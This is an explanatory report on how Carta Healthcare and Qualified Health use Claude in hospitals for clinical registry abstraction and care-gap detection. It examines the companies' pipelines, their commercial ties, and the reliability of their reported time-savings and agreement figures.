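# Early hospital deployments of Claude: Carta Healthcare and the University of Texas System

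## What was announced in January 2026, and by whom

Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems that read and write text, made by the American company Anthropic. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and health companies. That same month, two smaller companies that build hospital software on Claude, Carta Healthcare and Qualified Health, described their work. Carta Healthcare helps trained staff turn patients' charts into entries in medical databases. Qualified Health's software searches charts at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) for patients who may be missing recommended heart treatment. Nearly all public information about how well either system works comes from the companies that sell it.

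### Charts, registries and care gaps

A hospital keeps an electronic health record (EHR) for each patient. Part of it is structured data, which consists of values in fixed fields, such as a blood glucose result with its date and time. The rest is unstructured free text, such as a surgeon's remark that a wound looked red on the third day. Greg Miller, a Carta vice-president, told Chowdhry (2025, *Carta Healthcare*) that 70 to 80 percent of clinical data is in unstructured notes. Ordinary software can sort and count the structured data, but people have mostly had to read the free text themselves. Both companies now use Claude for much of that reading.

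Some of the reading serves clinical registries, which are standardised databases of patients who share a diagnosis or procedure. Hospitals that replace hips, for example, can each submit the same facts about every operation and then compare their infection rates. An abstractor, often a nurse, reads each patient's chart to answer the registry's fixed list of questions. This work is called clinical data abstraction. One question quoted in Anthropic's *How Carta Healthcare gets AI to reason like a clinical abstractor* (2026) is whether the patient went home with a prescription for aspirin. The chart may mention aspirin many times, and the abstractor has to distinguish doses given on the ward from a prescription at discharge.

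A care gap is a difference between the treatment a guideline recommends for a patient and what the patient receives. Anthropic's *Qualified Health and the University of Texas System use Claude* describes a typical case, in which a patient newly diagnosed with heart failure starts on drugs or doses that do not match the latest guideline. The hospital's cardiologists know the guideline but are unaware of the patient.

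Precision and recall measure how well a system finds such people. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags. A smoke alarm that detects every fire but usually goes off because someone is making toast has high recall and low precision. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients have a care gap and the software flags 50 people, 40 of whom are among the 100. Precision is 40/50, or 80%, and recall is 40/100, or 40%. Doctors who review only the 50 flagged charts can calculate precision but not recall, because they never see the 60 patients the software missed.

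### Who sells what to whom

Former OpenAI executives and researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. Anthropic offers Claude to hospitals directly, but in both deployments the hospital buys from an intermediary.

Carta Healthcare, of San Francisco, grew out of a project at Stanford Children's Hospital. Miller told Chowdhry that a team there had waited 18 months for data on operating-room supplies before Matt Hollingsworth, then a business student, wrote a program to extract it. The company was founded in 2017 and, by Anthropic's count, supports more than 125 hospitals. It sells abstraction in two forms. A hospital can hand the work to Carta, which employs more than 200 abstractors, or have its own abstractors use Carta's software, Lighthouse. The second option is newer, and Miller connected it with the arrival of large language models. Carta uses Claude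 through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service on which Amazon rents out AI models, according to Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude*.

Qualified Health, a younger company based in Palo Alto, dates from 2023. Its chief executive, Justin Norden, is a physician and computer scientist who previously ran an algorithm-safety company. It sells whole health systems a single platform that combines a chat assistant, automated workflows and tools for monitoring them. In March, when it announced that it had raised $125 million, Qualified Health (2026) listed Mercy, Emory Healthcare and Jefferson Health among its customers besides the University of Texas. The company reported more than 500,000 users in that release, but Fierce Healthcare's *Qualified Health locks in $125M in fresh funding to scale enterprise AI*, a report on the same round, gives 400,000, so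 even simple counts may be unreliable.

The buyer in Texas is the University of Texas System (UT System), a public university system with eight health institutions. One of them, UTMB, runs hospitals and clinics along the Texas Gulf Coast. Peter McCaffrey, its chief digital and AI officer, speaks for the hospital in most of the published material. He also chairs UT REAL Health AI, the state-funded programme through which the UT System is adopting Qualified Health's tools (UT System, *R.E.A.L. Health AI*). In *New free AI platform coming to campus community Feb. 20*, Raynor-Keck (2026) told staff at UTHealth Houston, a sister institution, that the UT System funds the platform and that it gives access to multiple AI models. Staff who use Qualified Health are therefore not necessarily using Claude.

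### The four announcements

The first announcement came on 6 January, when Qualified Health (2026) issued a release about its partnership with the UT System, which it said serves more than two million patients a year. The plan covered a chat platform for clinicians, AI agents for staff, quality registries and tools to identify care gaps. It followed pilot projects at UTMB and at the university's health science centre in San Antonio. The release does not mention Claude or Anthropic.

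Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, linked the date to the start of the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference, an investors' meeting in San Francisco. OpenAI had released its own health product days earlier, and Kahn saw the timing as a sign of competition between AI laboratories for lucrative industries. Fierce Healthcare's report on the launch included a statement from Norden praising Anthropic's work on safety.

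On 12 January, Carta Healthcare (2026) published a release about its growth in the previous year. The company said it had doubled its revenue, signed 25 new contracts, hired 144 people and kept every customer. It credited demand for "Hybrid Intelligence", its name for AI that proposes answers for a human abstractor to check, and said that customers cut their abstraction time by up to 66%. This release doesn't mention Claude or Anthropic either. The link between Carta's figures and Claude comes from Anthropic's customer story, which has the same 66% figure in its title.

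On 21 January, Qualified Health (2026) issued a release linking the University of Texas deployment to Claude. The headline presented the launch as a joint one with Anthropic, and the release included a statement from Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences. The system was now live at UTMB, the first site, and had begun with gaps in cardiology care. Qualified Health listed early results without figures, including "a high level of agreement" between the software and the clinicians who reviewed cases. If those clinicians saw only flagged patients, their agreement reflects the software's precision but not its recall.

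The release quotes two University of Texas officials, McCaffrey and Zain Kazmi, the UT System's chief digital and analytics officer. Their statements are identical to those they gave on 6 January. Both officials endorse the partnership with Qualified Health, but neither mentions Claude, so their statements are not a hospital's assessment of Anthropic's model. McCaffrey does discuss the heart-failure work in Anthropic's customer story. In April, UTMB Health (2026) introduced a web-search tool for its staff and, in its own announcement, described the tool as the product of a partnership with Qualified Health and Anthropic.

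### What Claude for Healthcare contains, and what the hospitals run

The launch had three main parts for organisations. The first was a set of products that Anthropic calls "HIPAA-ready", after the US law on how hospitals and their contractors handle identifiable health information. The second was a group of connectors that let Claude search outside databases: Medicare's coverage rules, the ICD-10 codes for diagnoses and procedures, the national register of healthcare providers, and PubMed, an index of more than 35 million pieces of biomedical literature. The third was a pair of agent skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. One helps developers work with FHIR, the standard format for exchanging data between health systems. The other is a template for reviewing prior authorisation requests, where an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient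 receives it. For individuals, Anthropic added ways to link Claude to their medical records and fitness data.

"These are not new models or even new products," Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare. He described the launch as a coherent set of connectors for the models and products Anthropic already had.

Carta and Qualified Health both run Claude models inside their own software, and nothing published shows that either uses the new connectors. The connectors may not matter much here, because they supply public reference material such as billing codes and coverage rules, while both companies' products depend on the patient's chart. Each company built its own software to collect the chart and pass the relevant parts to the model. The FHIR skill could in principle help with that work, but neither company has said that it does.

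The model versions support the same conclusion. As published, Carta's pipeline, which extracts evidence and then drafts answers from it, used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Qualified Health built its platform with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's latest model at the launch was Claude Opus 4.5, which the company credited with large gains on simulated medical tasks. Those gains are weak evidence about Carta's reported results, which Anthropic attributes to a pipeline built on earlier models. The companies may well have changed models since. Andrew Crowder, Carta's vice-president of engineering, has praised Bedrock for making the newest models quick to deploy.

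Norden describes the division of labour by saying, "Claude is the engine, and we're building the car". The comparison is fair, and it affects how to read every number about either deployment. A good result at a hospital reflects the choice of records, the wording of the instructions and the people who check the output, as well as the model. A hospital that bought Claude alone would have to supply the rest itself.

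### The sources and their commercial interests

Norden's comparison comes from *How health systems navigate patient data with Claude*, an advertisement in the form of an interview, which Axios published under the label "A message from: Anthropic". The other detailed accounts are press releases and the customer stories on Anthropic's website, which exist to sell Claude. Independent reporters covered the launch and Qualified Health's funding, but they relied on executives for information about performance and did not test either system. Norden's sentence calling safety "non-negotiable in healthcare" appears in Fierce Healthcare's report, in the customer story and on Anthropic's product page *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, but all three repeat the same statement from one business partner.

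The companies chose which customers and results to publish, and they would be unlikely to feature a hospital where the software did poorly. The claims and numbers in these customer stories could still be accurate, since a company that misled hospitals about its product would risk losing them as customers.

Several of Carta's investors are health systems or their venture arms, so a hospital's decision to use Carta's products is not necessarily an independent endorsement. Carta raised $18.25 million in May 2025 from a group that included Memorial Hermann Health System and funds belonging to UPMC, MemorialCare, UNC Health, Tampa General Hospital and Mass General Brigham (Carta Healthcare, 2025). The chief executive, Brent Dover, thanked the investing health systems for their "support and adoption of our solutions" but did not specify which of them had adopted Carta's products.

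Mass General Brigham is the clearest case of an investor that was also a customer. *Mass General Brigham, MemorialCare join $20M funding round for clinical data company*, a Becker's Hospital Review article on a 2022 round, lists it as an investor and as one of the 20 health systems that Carta then worked with. Memorial Hermann and UNC Health are probably customers too, but the evidence is second-hand. Altss' *Carta Healthcare*, a profile in an investment database, reports that Carta's website names both. UPMC led the 2025 round but does not seem to have been a customer at the time, since its venture arm, UPMC Enterprises, spoke only of plans to "explore opportunities to implement" Carta's products. UPMC had also sold Carta a company called Realyze Intelligence the year before. Carta named UnityPoint Health as an investor in an earlier round. The funding announcements do not show whether UnityPoint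 Health, MemorialCare or Tampa General was a customer.

The American College of Cardiology, the professional society of American heart specialists, has a longer-standing stake. Its money launched Carta as a formal company, Miller said, and it still holds a seat on the board. The College also runs national registries of heart procedures, so it collects the kind of data that hospitals pay Carta to prepare. An investor's endorsement is weaker evidence than one from a hospital with nothing to gain from Carta's success, though it may still rest on real experience of the product. Anthropic does not name the 14-hospital system behind Carta's most detailed figures, so readers cannot tell whether that system has a stake in Carta.

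It is unclear whether Anthropic owns part of Qualified Health. The investors in the March 2026 round included the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for start-ups that use Anthropic's technology. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, which set up the fund with Anthropic, finances it and so has money in Qualified Health. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Menlo Ventures Launch $100 Million AI Startup Fund* noted. When the fund began in 2024, MediaPost's *Menlo Ventures Forms $100M AI Fund, Takes Page From 2008 Apple Deal* reported that Anthropic would take no stake in the start-ups but would give them contacts and credits for using Claude. Yet Fenwick, the law firm that represented Qualified Health in the round, lists Anthropic as a new investor separately from the fund. Qualified Health's release lists the fund but not Anthropic. Another venture firm, Frist Cressey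 Ventures, has backed both Qualified Health and Carta.

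## How Carta's software answers a registry question

Lighthouse, Carta's platform for clinical data abstraction, handles each registry question separately. It gathers material from the patient's chart, has Claude draft an answer, and shows the draft to an abstractor, who accepts or corrects it. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's two articles about Carta, which outline the design but leave out much that an engineer would want to see, including the prompts (the written instructions Claude receives).

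### Finding the evidence, then drafting an answer

In the first phase, according to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 extracted relevant evidence from the structured data and clinical notes. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and Sonnet is a larger and more capable line. Anthropic does not explain how the two models divided the work. Cost is a likely reason for using a small model, because charts are long. *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of electronic health records* studied 222 people with lung cancer, whose records averaged 248 pages per patient. That study also used a two-stage system, built partly with cost in mind.

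In the second phase, a Sonnet model (Anthropic does not give the version) scores and ranks the extracted evidence, then drafts an answer with a justification and citations to the medical record. The ranking matters because a chart often contains several possible answers to the same question, such as five different weights from one hospital stay.

Splitting the work this way should make mistakes easier to diagnose. If the right passage never reached the second phase, the extraction failed. If the passage did reach it, the fault lies in how the model used it. But the second model depends on the first, so it may write a confident, well-cited answer without receiving a note that would have changed it.

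The abstractor then sees the proposed answer, the evidence for it and Claude's rationale. Carta attributes its time savings largely to this step, since checking a cited passage is quicker than searching for it. Anthropic says the software can also find evidence that people easily miss, including notes from visits years earlier. One experienced abstractor, who was sceptical at first, now also uses Lighthouse on complex cases as a second check for details such as drugs given after an operation.

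### The models have probably changed

Amazon has since withdrawn both named models from Bedrock, its cloud service. *Model lifecycle*, a page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave 19 June 2026 as the end date for Haiku 3.5, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gave 14 October for Sonnet 4. Requests to a model fail after its end date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, and AWS does not move customers to a newer model automatically.

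Carta has therefore almost certainly adopted newer models, but no published source names them. In June, Carta Healthcare (2026) announced that Lighthouse supports 21 additional registries but did not mention a model. A July release from the company describes its AI as "built on Anthropic's Claude" but gives no version.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommends Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Haiku 3.5, and Sonnet 5.5 for Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 became available on Bedrock in October 2025. According to AWS's *Claude 4.5 Haiku by Anthropic now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), it matched Sonnet 4 at coding, computer use and agent tasks, at a much lower cost. AWS did not claim the same for reading charts, but if it holds there, Carta could now give Haiku 4.5 work that used to need a larger model. The current pipeline is probably better than the one Anthropic described, though how much better is unknown.

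### Why rules and older software fell short

Carta used older kinds of AI before it adopted large language models. Greg Miller told Chowdhry that the first platform ran on "old school AI", meaning machine learning and an earlier generation of natural language processing (NLP), software that picks out patterns in text.

The traditional way to automate abstraction is to list the ways clinicians record a finding and write a rule for each, but hospitals record the same finding differently. Suppose a registry question is about wound infections. At one hospital the surgeon ticks a box, and a rule that checks for the tick works well. At another the surgeon writes "incision red, pus expressed, opened at bedside", and the rule misses it. A programmer could add a search for the word "infection", but it would also match "no sign of infection". Every new hospital brings more exceptions. Carta's Andrew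 Crowder told Anthropic that conventional data extraction also often breaks when a hospital upgrades its EHR.

Many questions also depend on when something happened and why. For example, a registry question may be whether the patient received antibiotics within the correct window before the incision. To answer it, a system must find the antibiotic in the chart, the times of the dose and the incision, and some indication that the drug was meant to prevent infection rather than treat one. Charts can also be ambiguous. According to Anthropic, three abstractors can review the same cardiac case and reach different but defensible answers, for instance when a physician's notes conflict with the imaging.

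It is hard to tell how much the switch to language models improved accuracy. Xsolis' *Season 1*, a summary of a podcast interview with Miller, reports a rise from 20–30% to 95% after Carta rebuilt its platform. HealthcareNOW Radio's *AI in Clinical Registries, Data Abstraction* (2026) dates the episode to 22 January. The summary does not define accuracy, and the lower figure might be the share of questions the old software could answer at all. The summary also dates Carta's use of AI to 1999, 18 years before the company existed. The percentages are therefore weak evidence, but a large improvement is plausible because rule-based software handles free text poorly.

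### A worked question: the last glucose before a procedure

One registry question Anthropic quotes asks for the patient's most recent glucose before the procedure. In an invented example, a patient's hip replacement is scheduled for 08:00 on 3 March, but the operating room is running late and the surgeon starts at 09:40. The patient's chart contains four glucose readings.

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Place in the chart |
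|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 18:10 | 142 | Laboratory result |
| 3 March, 06:15 | 128 | Laboratory result |
| 3 March, 09:05 | 156 | Nurse's free-text note |
| 3 March, 13:30 | 211 | Laboratory result |

The correct answer is 156, assuming the registry accepts a nurse's bedside reading. Lighthouse first needs the procedure's start time, 09:40. Anthropic reports that Carta's software puts this time into a prompt for the most recent glucose reading before it. The first phase should return the readings with their times and locations. The second phase should rule out the 13:30 result, rank the 09:05 reading above the two earlier ones, and propose 156 with a citation to the nurse's note. The abstractor opens the note, confirms the time and accepts the answer.

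Suppose the prompt asks for the last glucose before the procedure but omits the start time. Claude has to work out from the extracted material when the surgery began. If nothing there gives a time, it may choose the latest reading, 211, which the laboratory reported almost four hours after the operation started. The registry would then wrongly show that the patient entered surgery with high blood sugar. Anthropic gives a similar example about weight, where the most recent value in the chart dates from two days after the operation.

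Claude could make a subtler mistake if it finds the booking and takes 08:00 as the start. It would then exclude the nurse's reading and answer 128. An abstractor would probably notice that 211 came from the afternoon, but 128 is harder to catch because it is a real result from the morning of the surgery and the citation leads to it correctly. Only someone who knew about the 09:05 note or checked the actual start time would see the problem.

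If every reading were in a structured field, an ordinary database query could answer this question by discarding those after 09:40 and returning the latest of the rest. Health Catalyst's *Healthcare.AI* describes a similar approach in a rival product, which copies laboratory results and demographic details straight from the record and uses AI only where a field needs interpretation. In the invented chart, a direct copy would miss the last reading before surgery, which is only in a note, and return 128. Whether Claude adds anything for glucose therefore depends on how often nurses and doctors record such values only in free text, and no published figure establishes this for Carta's hospitals.

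### Aspirin on the ward and aspirin to take home

Determining whether a patient went home with a prescription for aspirin requires more than getting the time right. Another invented patient arrives with a heart attack. The emergency department gives aspirin at once, and the ward gives a smaller dose every morning, including at 08:00 on the day of discharge. The cardiologist then stops aspirin because of bleeding and leaves it off the list of medicines to take home, so the correct answer is no.

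A keyword search would find many mentions of aspirin in this chart and return yes. A rule that looks for the latest record of aspirin before discharge would also return yes, because it would find the 08:00 dose. The answer depends on the kind of record, and the entry for a ward dose may use the same words as an order for aspirin at home.

Crowder (2025), in *Beyond Proof of Concept*, explains that a model can look for more information when a note leaves a question open. For example, if the note doesn't say whether a patient received a certain drug, the model can query a medication log instead of guessing. For this patient, the log would correctly show that the hospital gave aspirin, but the model would answer incorrectly if it treated that as evidence of a discharge prescription. Access to more of the chart helps only if the model also has a precise account of what the registry question means.

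Sometimes the answer depends on the registry's definition. A doctor might write "continue home medications" in the discharge summary of someone who was already taking aspirin before admission. One registry could count that as a prescription, while another could require an explicit order. The prompt needs to include the relevant definition because the patient's chart doesn't contain it. When Carta Healthcare added its 21 registries, Betsy Castillo, who runs abstraction at the company, said that "registries aren't interchangeable". Software that works for heart procedures may fail on trauma or newborn care.

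### Context engineering

Carta's engineers spend much of their effort on context engineering, which means choosing the records, time window and instructions a model receives for each question. The right choices vary greatly. A question about weight before surgery requires measurements up to the start of the procedure, while one about infection within 30 days requires notes from after the operation, possibly including a later clinic visit. For door-to-balloon time, the interval between a heart-attack patient's arrival and the opening of the blocked artery, the software needs two timestamps that different departments may have recorded.

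Crowder offers two reasons not to give Claude the entire chart. One patient's record may be too long for a model to process at once, and most of the material is irrelevant to the question or could even mislead the model. The first reason has probably weakened since he wrote, because newer models generally accept longer inputs, but the second still applies. For example, a patient who spends three weeks in hospital may have a hundred glucose readings, only one of which correctly answers the question.

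Matthew Mazzanti, a software engineering manager at Carta, told Anthropic that the hardest problems were in building this context, not in writing a perfect prompt. He thinks a straightforward prompt works if the context is right, and that no wording can make up for the wrong context. The glucose example makes this believable, because adding a single time to the prompt helps more there than any rewording could. Mazzanti is judging from experience, though, and neither company has published a test that runs the same model on the same charts with and without Carta's selection of context. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much of the system's accuracy comes from that selection.

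Leaving material out is also risky, because if the software never retrieves the nurse's note, Claude cannot use it and the abstractor will see no sign that it exists. A citation is good evidence that the chart contains the proposed answer, but much weaker evidence that there isn't a better one elsewhere in the chart.

### Testing each field, and changing prompts the same day

Mazzanti advises other companies to measure performance separately for each question, so that engineers can trace a failure to a prompt, a piece of context or a gap in retrieval. An overall score can hide a serious problem with one question. If the software answered 199 of a registry's 200 questions perfectly but got the aspirin question wrong half the time, its overall accuracy would be 99.75%, even though the hospital's aspirin figures would be unreliable.

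Abstractors are often the first to notice such a failure. They explain to Carta's team how clinicians document the item and what the prompt is missing, and the team adds this to the prompt. According to Anthropic, Carta can ship the revised version the same day. Hannah Glaser, who manages applications of AI at Carta, said that work that used to take months of engineering and quality checks for each registry now takes a week. With the older system, her team had to turn the same feedback into statistical models and custom code.

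The speed also creates a risk, because registries compare results over time and the effect of a new prompt can look like a change in care. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 heart patients a month. Of these, 85 have an explicit prescription for aspirin, 10 have only "continue home medications" with aspirin on the home list, and five have neither. Lighthouse counts the 10 ambiguous patients as having a prescription until a revised prompt takes effect on 1 July. If the abstractors accept the drafts both before and after the change, the hospital's rate drops from 95% to 85% although its doctors have done nothing differently.

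Carta could prevent this by running the new prompt on the earlier cases, or by holding changes in interpretation until the next registry year starts. It has not said publicly whether it does either, or whether it records which version of a prompt produced each answer. Crowder wrote that the safest systems connect their outputs to evidence, citations and an audit trail, but did not specify what the trail should contain.

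Abstractors change their interpretations too. Dover (2026), in *Why AI-Assisted 100% Registry Review Is Essential for Clinical Data Integrity*, cites a reliability study that found learning effects in every variable it tracked. He takes this to mean that an abstractor applied the same definitions differently as the work went on. Dover is Carta's chief executive and was arguing for a service it sells, but the comparison is fair. Carta could in principle use the date of a prompt change to find every case it affected, whereas a gradual shift in a nurse's judgement has no date to search from. However, a faulty prompt may do wider damage, because it could affect every hospital that shares it, while one nurse's drift affects only the charts that nurse reads.

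Replacing the model can have the same effect as rewriting the prompt. Crowder acknowledged that a prompt may perform differently after a model update and that prompts need continual maintenance. Bedrock's end dates for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 both fell in 2026, so a hospital that reports by calendar year may well have used different models to draft its January and December cases. Anthropic advises customers to test their applications on a new model well before the old one is retired. Carta has not published the results of any such test.

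Carta has disclosed fairly little about its testing. According to its customer story with Anthropic, the team's changes "can be tested in production the same day". In software, production means the live system, so this suggests that new prompts are tried on real cases. An abstractor reviews every draft, so a poor one may only take some extra time to correct, provided the abstractor notices the error. Running the new prompt first on a fixed set of charts with known answers would be a stronger safeguard.

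Carta seems to have wanted that kind of safeguard. In a job advertisement, *Clinical AI Engineer* (2025), Carta Healthcare sought someone to design "behavioral test suites", measure precision and recall, classify the software's errors, and track how often users correct the AI's answers. Its advertisement for a more senior post, *Clinical AI Product Lead*, added tests of factual accuracy and consistency and analysis of what caused failures. These measures are sensible, but the advertisements show what Carta planned to do, not what it does before a same-day release. The correction rate would be especially useful to outsiders because it would give some idea of how often Claude is wrong before a person intervenes, but no published source gives it.

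Audits provide a later check. Registries normally require audits of only a sample of cases. Cancer programmes, for example, must review at least 10% of their caseload each year, according to Dover. A small sample could easily include few cases from the weeks after a prompt change. In October, Carta Healthcare reported on audits at 11 hospitals in which its team had checked every field with AI support and found the same error repeated across many cases. Such audits could expose a faulty prompt, but the company described using them to train abstractors and did not report whether any of the errors had followed a change of prompt or model.

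Medisolv, another vendor of abstraction software, says that when it introduces AI for a set of measures, it typically compares the output with several experts' answers and has another expert adjudicate. Carta may do something equally rigorous, but its public descriptions do not give a protocol in this much detail.

### Why Carta chose Claude

Security was the deciding factor in Carta's choice of Claude, according to its customer story with Anthropic. Claude was available on Amazon Bedrock, which offered privacy protections and an assurance that nobody would use customers' data to train models. Crowder also said no other model on Bedrock showed the same capacity for reasoning and understanding. Glaser made a similar claim about interpreting clinical documents and said Carta had evaluated several models.

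Security explains Carta's choice of Bedrock better than its choice of Claude. Bedrock also hosts models from Meta, Mistral, Cohere and others, and if the protections belong to the service, they presumably cover those models too. Claude's advantage over them would then be mainly how well it reads charts. Carta has published no comparison data and has not named the other models or given the number of charts, the questions or the scores. The staff's judgement deserves some weight because they know the work well and had a practical interest in getting it right, but they gave it in articles that Anthropic published to promote Claude.

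As his remaining reason, Crowder said that Anthropic's published research on bias and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, had helped Carta pass "rigorous hospital AI reviews". Many hospitals have committees that review AI products before staff can use them on patients' records, so having research to show them is a believable commercial advantage. However, research on a model's general behaviour does not measure how accurately Lighthouse fills in a registry.

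Even a full comparison from the time of Carta's choice would now be out of date. The two models Anthropic named in the pipeline are no longer available on Bedrock, and the competing models have changed. A hospital considering Lighthouse today would learn more by testing the current version on its own charts.

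## What Carta's figures from 14 hospitals show

The most detailed results for Lighthouse come from one large, unnamed health system. Its 14 hospitals abstract more than 22,000 surgical cases a year for a single registry, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP). In its customer story, Anthropic reports that Lighthouse cut the time for a routine case from 30 minutes to between 15 and 22, and for a complex case from five or six hours to 90 minutes, saving a total of 3,667 to 6,050 hours a year. It also reports an inter-rater reliability (IRR) of 99%, which measures how often two people who abstract the same case give the same answers.

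NSQIP compares hospitals on what happens to patients after surgery, such as infections and heart problems. It grew out of work by Veterans Affairs researchers in the late 1980s, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research. The American College of Surgeons now runs it and adjusts the results for risk, so that a hospital doesn't look worse merely for treating older and sicker patients. The college's *ACS NSQIP Recognizes 76 Hospitals for Achieving Meritorious Outcomes* (2025) lists 609 hospitals as eligible for an award covering eight areas of surgical care. Each NSQIP case has about 150 variables.

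Hospitals generally submit a sample of their operations. According to a presentation by Cook County Health (2024), one public hospital in Chicago samples 40 cases every eight days. That is about 1,800 a year. The 14 hospitals in Carta's example average about 1,570 each, so the total of 22,000 is believable.

### The hours saved

At 30 minutes each, 22,000 cases take 11,000 hours, which matches the total Anthropic gives. Cutting each case to 22 minutes would save about 2,930 hours a year, and cutting it to 15 would save 5,500, but both results are lower than the published savings.

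| Starting from | Minutes per case | Hours saved a year | Cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported case times | 15–22 | 2,930–5,500 | 27–50% |
| The reported annual savings | 13.5–20 | 3,667–6,050 | 33–55% |
| The headline of "up to 66%" | 10.2 | 7,260 | 66% |

3,667 is a third of 11,000 to the nearest hour, and 6,050 is exactly 55% of it, so someone probably multiplied the old total by two percentages instead of adding up the time that abstractors recorded. A less likely explanation for the difference between the first two rows is that the 30 minutes describes only routine cases. If so, 130 to 220 complex cases a year, at most 1% of the total, would lift the savings to the published level.

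The headline figure of "up to 66%" is too high for this health system's routine cases and too low for its complex ones, where a drop to 90 minutes is a cut of 70 to 75%. The figure may come from customers whose cases took longer to begin with. Elsewhere in the same story, Anthropic gives an average of one hour per case, and a drop from 60 minutes to 20 would be a cut of two-thirds. Anthropic's April article also says that a routine case can take 60 minutes and that this adds up to more than 11,000 hours a year for a large health system, but 22,000 cases at 60 minutes each would take 22,000 hours.

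Even the lowest of these savings is worth having, since 2,930 hours is about one and a half full-time jobs. But a hospital planning its staffing would want to know where the times came from, and Anthropic doesn't explain who timed the cases, how many they timed, or whether the 15 minutes includes correcting wrong drafts.

Anthropic also advertises savings of more than 50% on the cost of abstraction, but doesn't tie that figure to the 14 hospitals. Savings that large would be surprising there, because if wages fall in line with hours, the system saves between 33% and 55% of its wage bill and has to pay for Lighthouse out of that. Greg Miller's account of a different customer makes the claim easier to understand. He told Chowdhry that a health system that hired Carta in 2021 went from nine cardiovascular abstractors to three while its abstraction costs fell by 50%. Costs fell by less than the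 two-thirds cut in staff, presumably because the health system was now paying Carta. Carta's own abstractors were the main users of its technology in those years, so much of that saving may have come from outsourcing the work.

### Claims older than the models

Carta was already advertising nearly the same results before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two Claude models in Carta's published pipeline, in May 2025. In a release about a business award on 6 January 2025, Carta said that hospitals on its platform cut their time per case by two-thirds, lowered costs by more than 50% and achieved an average IRR of 98% to 99% (Carta Healthcare, 2025). It repeated all three figures on 11 February in a release about a survey of abstractors (Carta Healthcare, 2025). The other model, Claude Haiku 3.5, had been available for only about two months when the first release came out.

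Sonnet 4 therefore can't be the origin of the two-thirds figure. Carta may have been using an earlier Claude model, but neither release names one, and in October 2024 the company called its process "large language model-agnostic" (Carta Healthcare, 2024). Carta has also worded the claim more cautiously over time. In early 2025 it described the cut as "by two-thirds", and its later release about its 2025 Merit Award said "by up to two-thirds". The current "up to 66%" is the same claim as a percentage.

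Figures that are older still are hard to compare. *Unlock the Power of Your Data*, an undated promotional page from the American College of Cardiology, advertises a 20% cut in time and cost for Atlas, the product that came before Lighthouse. VatorNews (2022) reported that Carta's software and staff reduced an hour of a nurse's work to a 15-minute review, a cut of 75%, and saved customers 30% to 50% of their costs. The same article put Carta in 245 hospitals. Anthropic now gives the number as more than 125, although Carta says it has never lost a customer, so the company has probably changed how it counts hospitals. It may also have changed how it measures time savings.

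Claude may still account for much of the result. Anthropic says it let Carta automate complex questions that had been impossible to automate before, but an older system that handled the easy questions might have produced a similar average. Finding out would take a trial in which the same abstractors worked through comparable charts with the old and new pipelines, and Carta has not published one.

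Abstractors seem more likely to expect AI to speed up their work than to improve its quality. In the survey Carta released in February 2025, 85% agreed that automation would save time, effort and costs, but only 50% agreed that AI would improve data quality.

### Agreement and accuracy

To measure IRR, a second abstractor goes through a completed case, and the hospital or registry counts how many answers match. The subtitle of Anthropic's April article reports this agreement as "99% accuracy", and the text describes IRR as the industry's standard measure of accuracy. Carta was more careful in its own releases from early 2025, which called IRR a measure of consistency. Two abstractors can agree on a wrong answer, and a high rate of agreement can hide serious mistakes about rare events, which include most surgical complications.

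Suppose two abstractors check the records of the same 1,000 patients for wound infections. Twenty of the patients had one. The first abstractor answers correctly for every patient. The second finds 12 of the 20 infections and reports two that never happened.

| | Second reader: infection | Second reader: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: infection | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First reader: none | 2 | 978 | 980 |
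| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

The two readers give the same answer for 990 patients, so their agreement is 99%. But the second reader finds only 12 of the 20 infections, a recall of 60%. If the hospital submitted that reader's answers, its infection rate would appear to be 1.4% instead of 2%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two readers would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader gave the same number of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Here both would say yes with probability 0.020 × 0.014 and both would say no with probability 0.980 × 0.986, so p_e is about 0.967. Kappa is then (0.990 − 0.967) / (1 − 0.967), or about 0.70, which is respectable but far less impressive than 99% agreement.

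A third reader who answered "no" every time without opening a chart would agree with the first on 98% of the patients, with a kappa of zero. According to Carta, NSQIP's benchmark for an audit score is also 98%. That score covers every field, including blood results, which nobody could guess this way. But many fields record complications that few patients have, so an average across all fields is a poor measure of whether a hospital is finding its patients' infections.

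With 150 variables per case, 1% disagreement comes to one or two answers in each chart, or about 33,000 a year across the 14 hospitals. Whether that is a problem depends on which answers they are. A discharge time that is off by ten minutes will hardly matter, but a missed infection affects what the registry exists to measure. Neither company has published agreement by field for this health system, or kappa, or recall for any complication. They also haven't published the system's IRR from before it adopted Lighthouse, so the 99% figure can't show whether agreement improved.

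Measuring accuracy requires correct answers to compare against. Medisolv, the rival vendor that has experts settle those answers, reports that its software matched them 95.2% of the time for a registry of heart procedures and 91.6% for a stroke registry. These figures are lower than Carta's 98–99%, but they don't show that Medisolv's product is worse. They probably describe the software's suggestions before a person corrects them, and they measure accuracy, which is harder to achieve than agreement.

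### Two readers with the same draft

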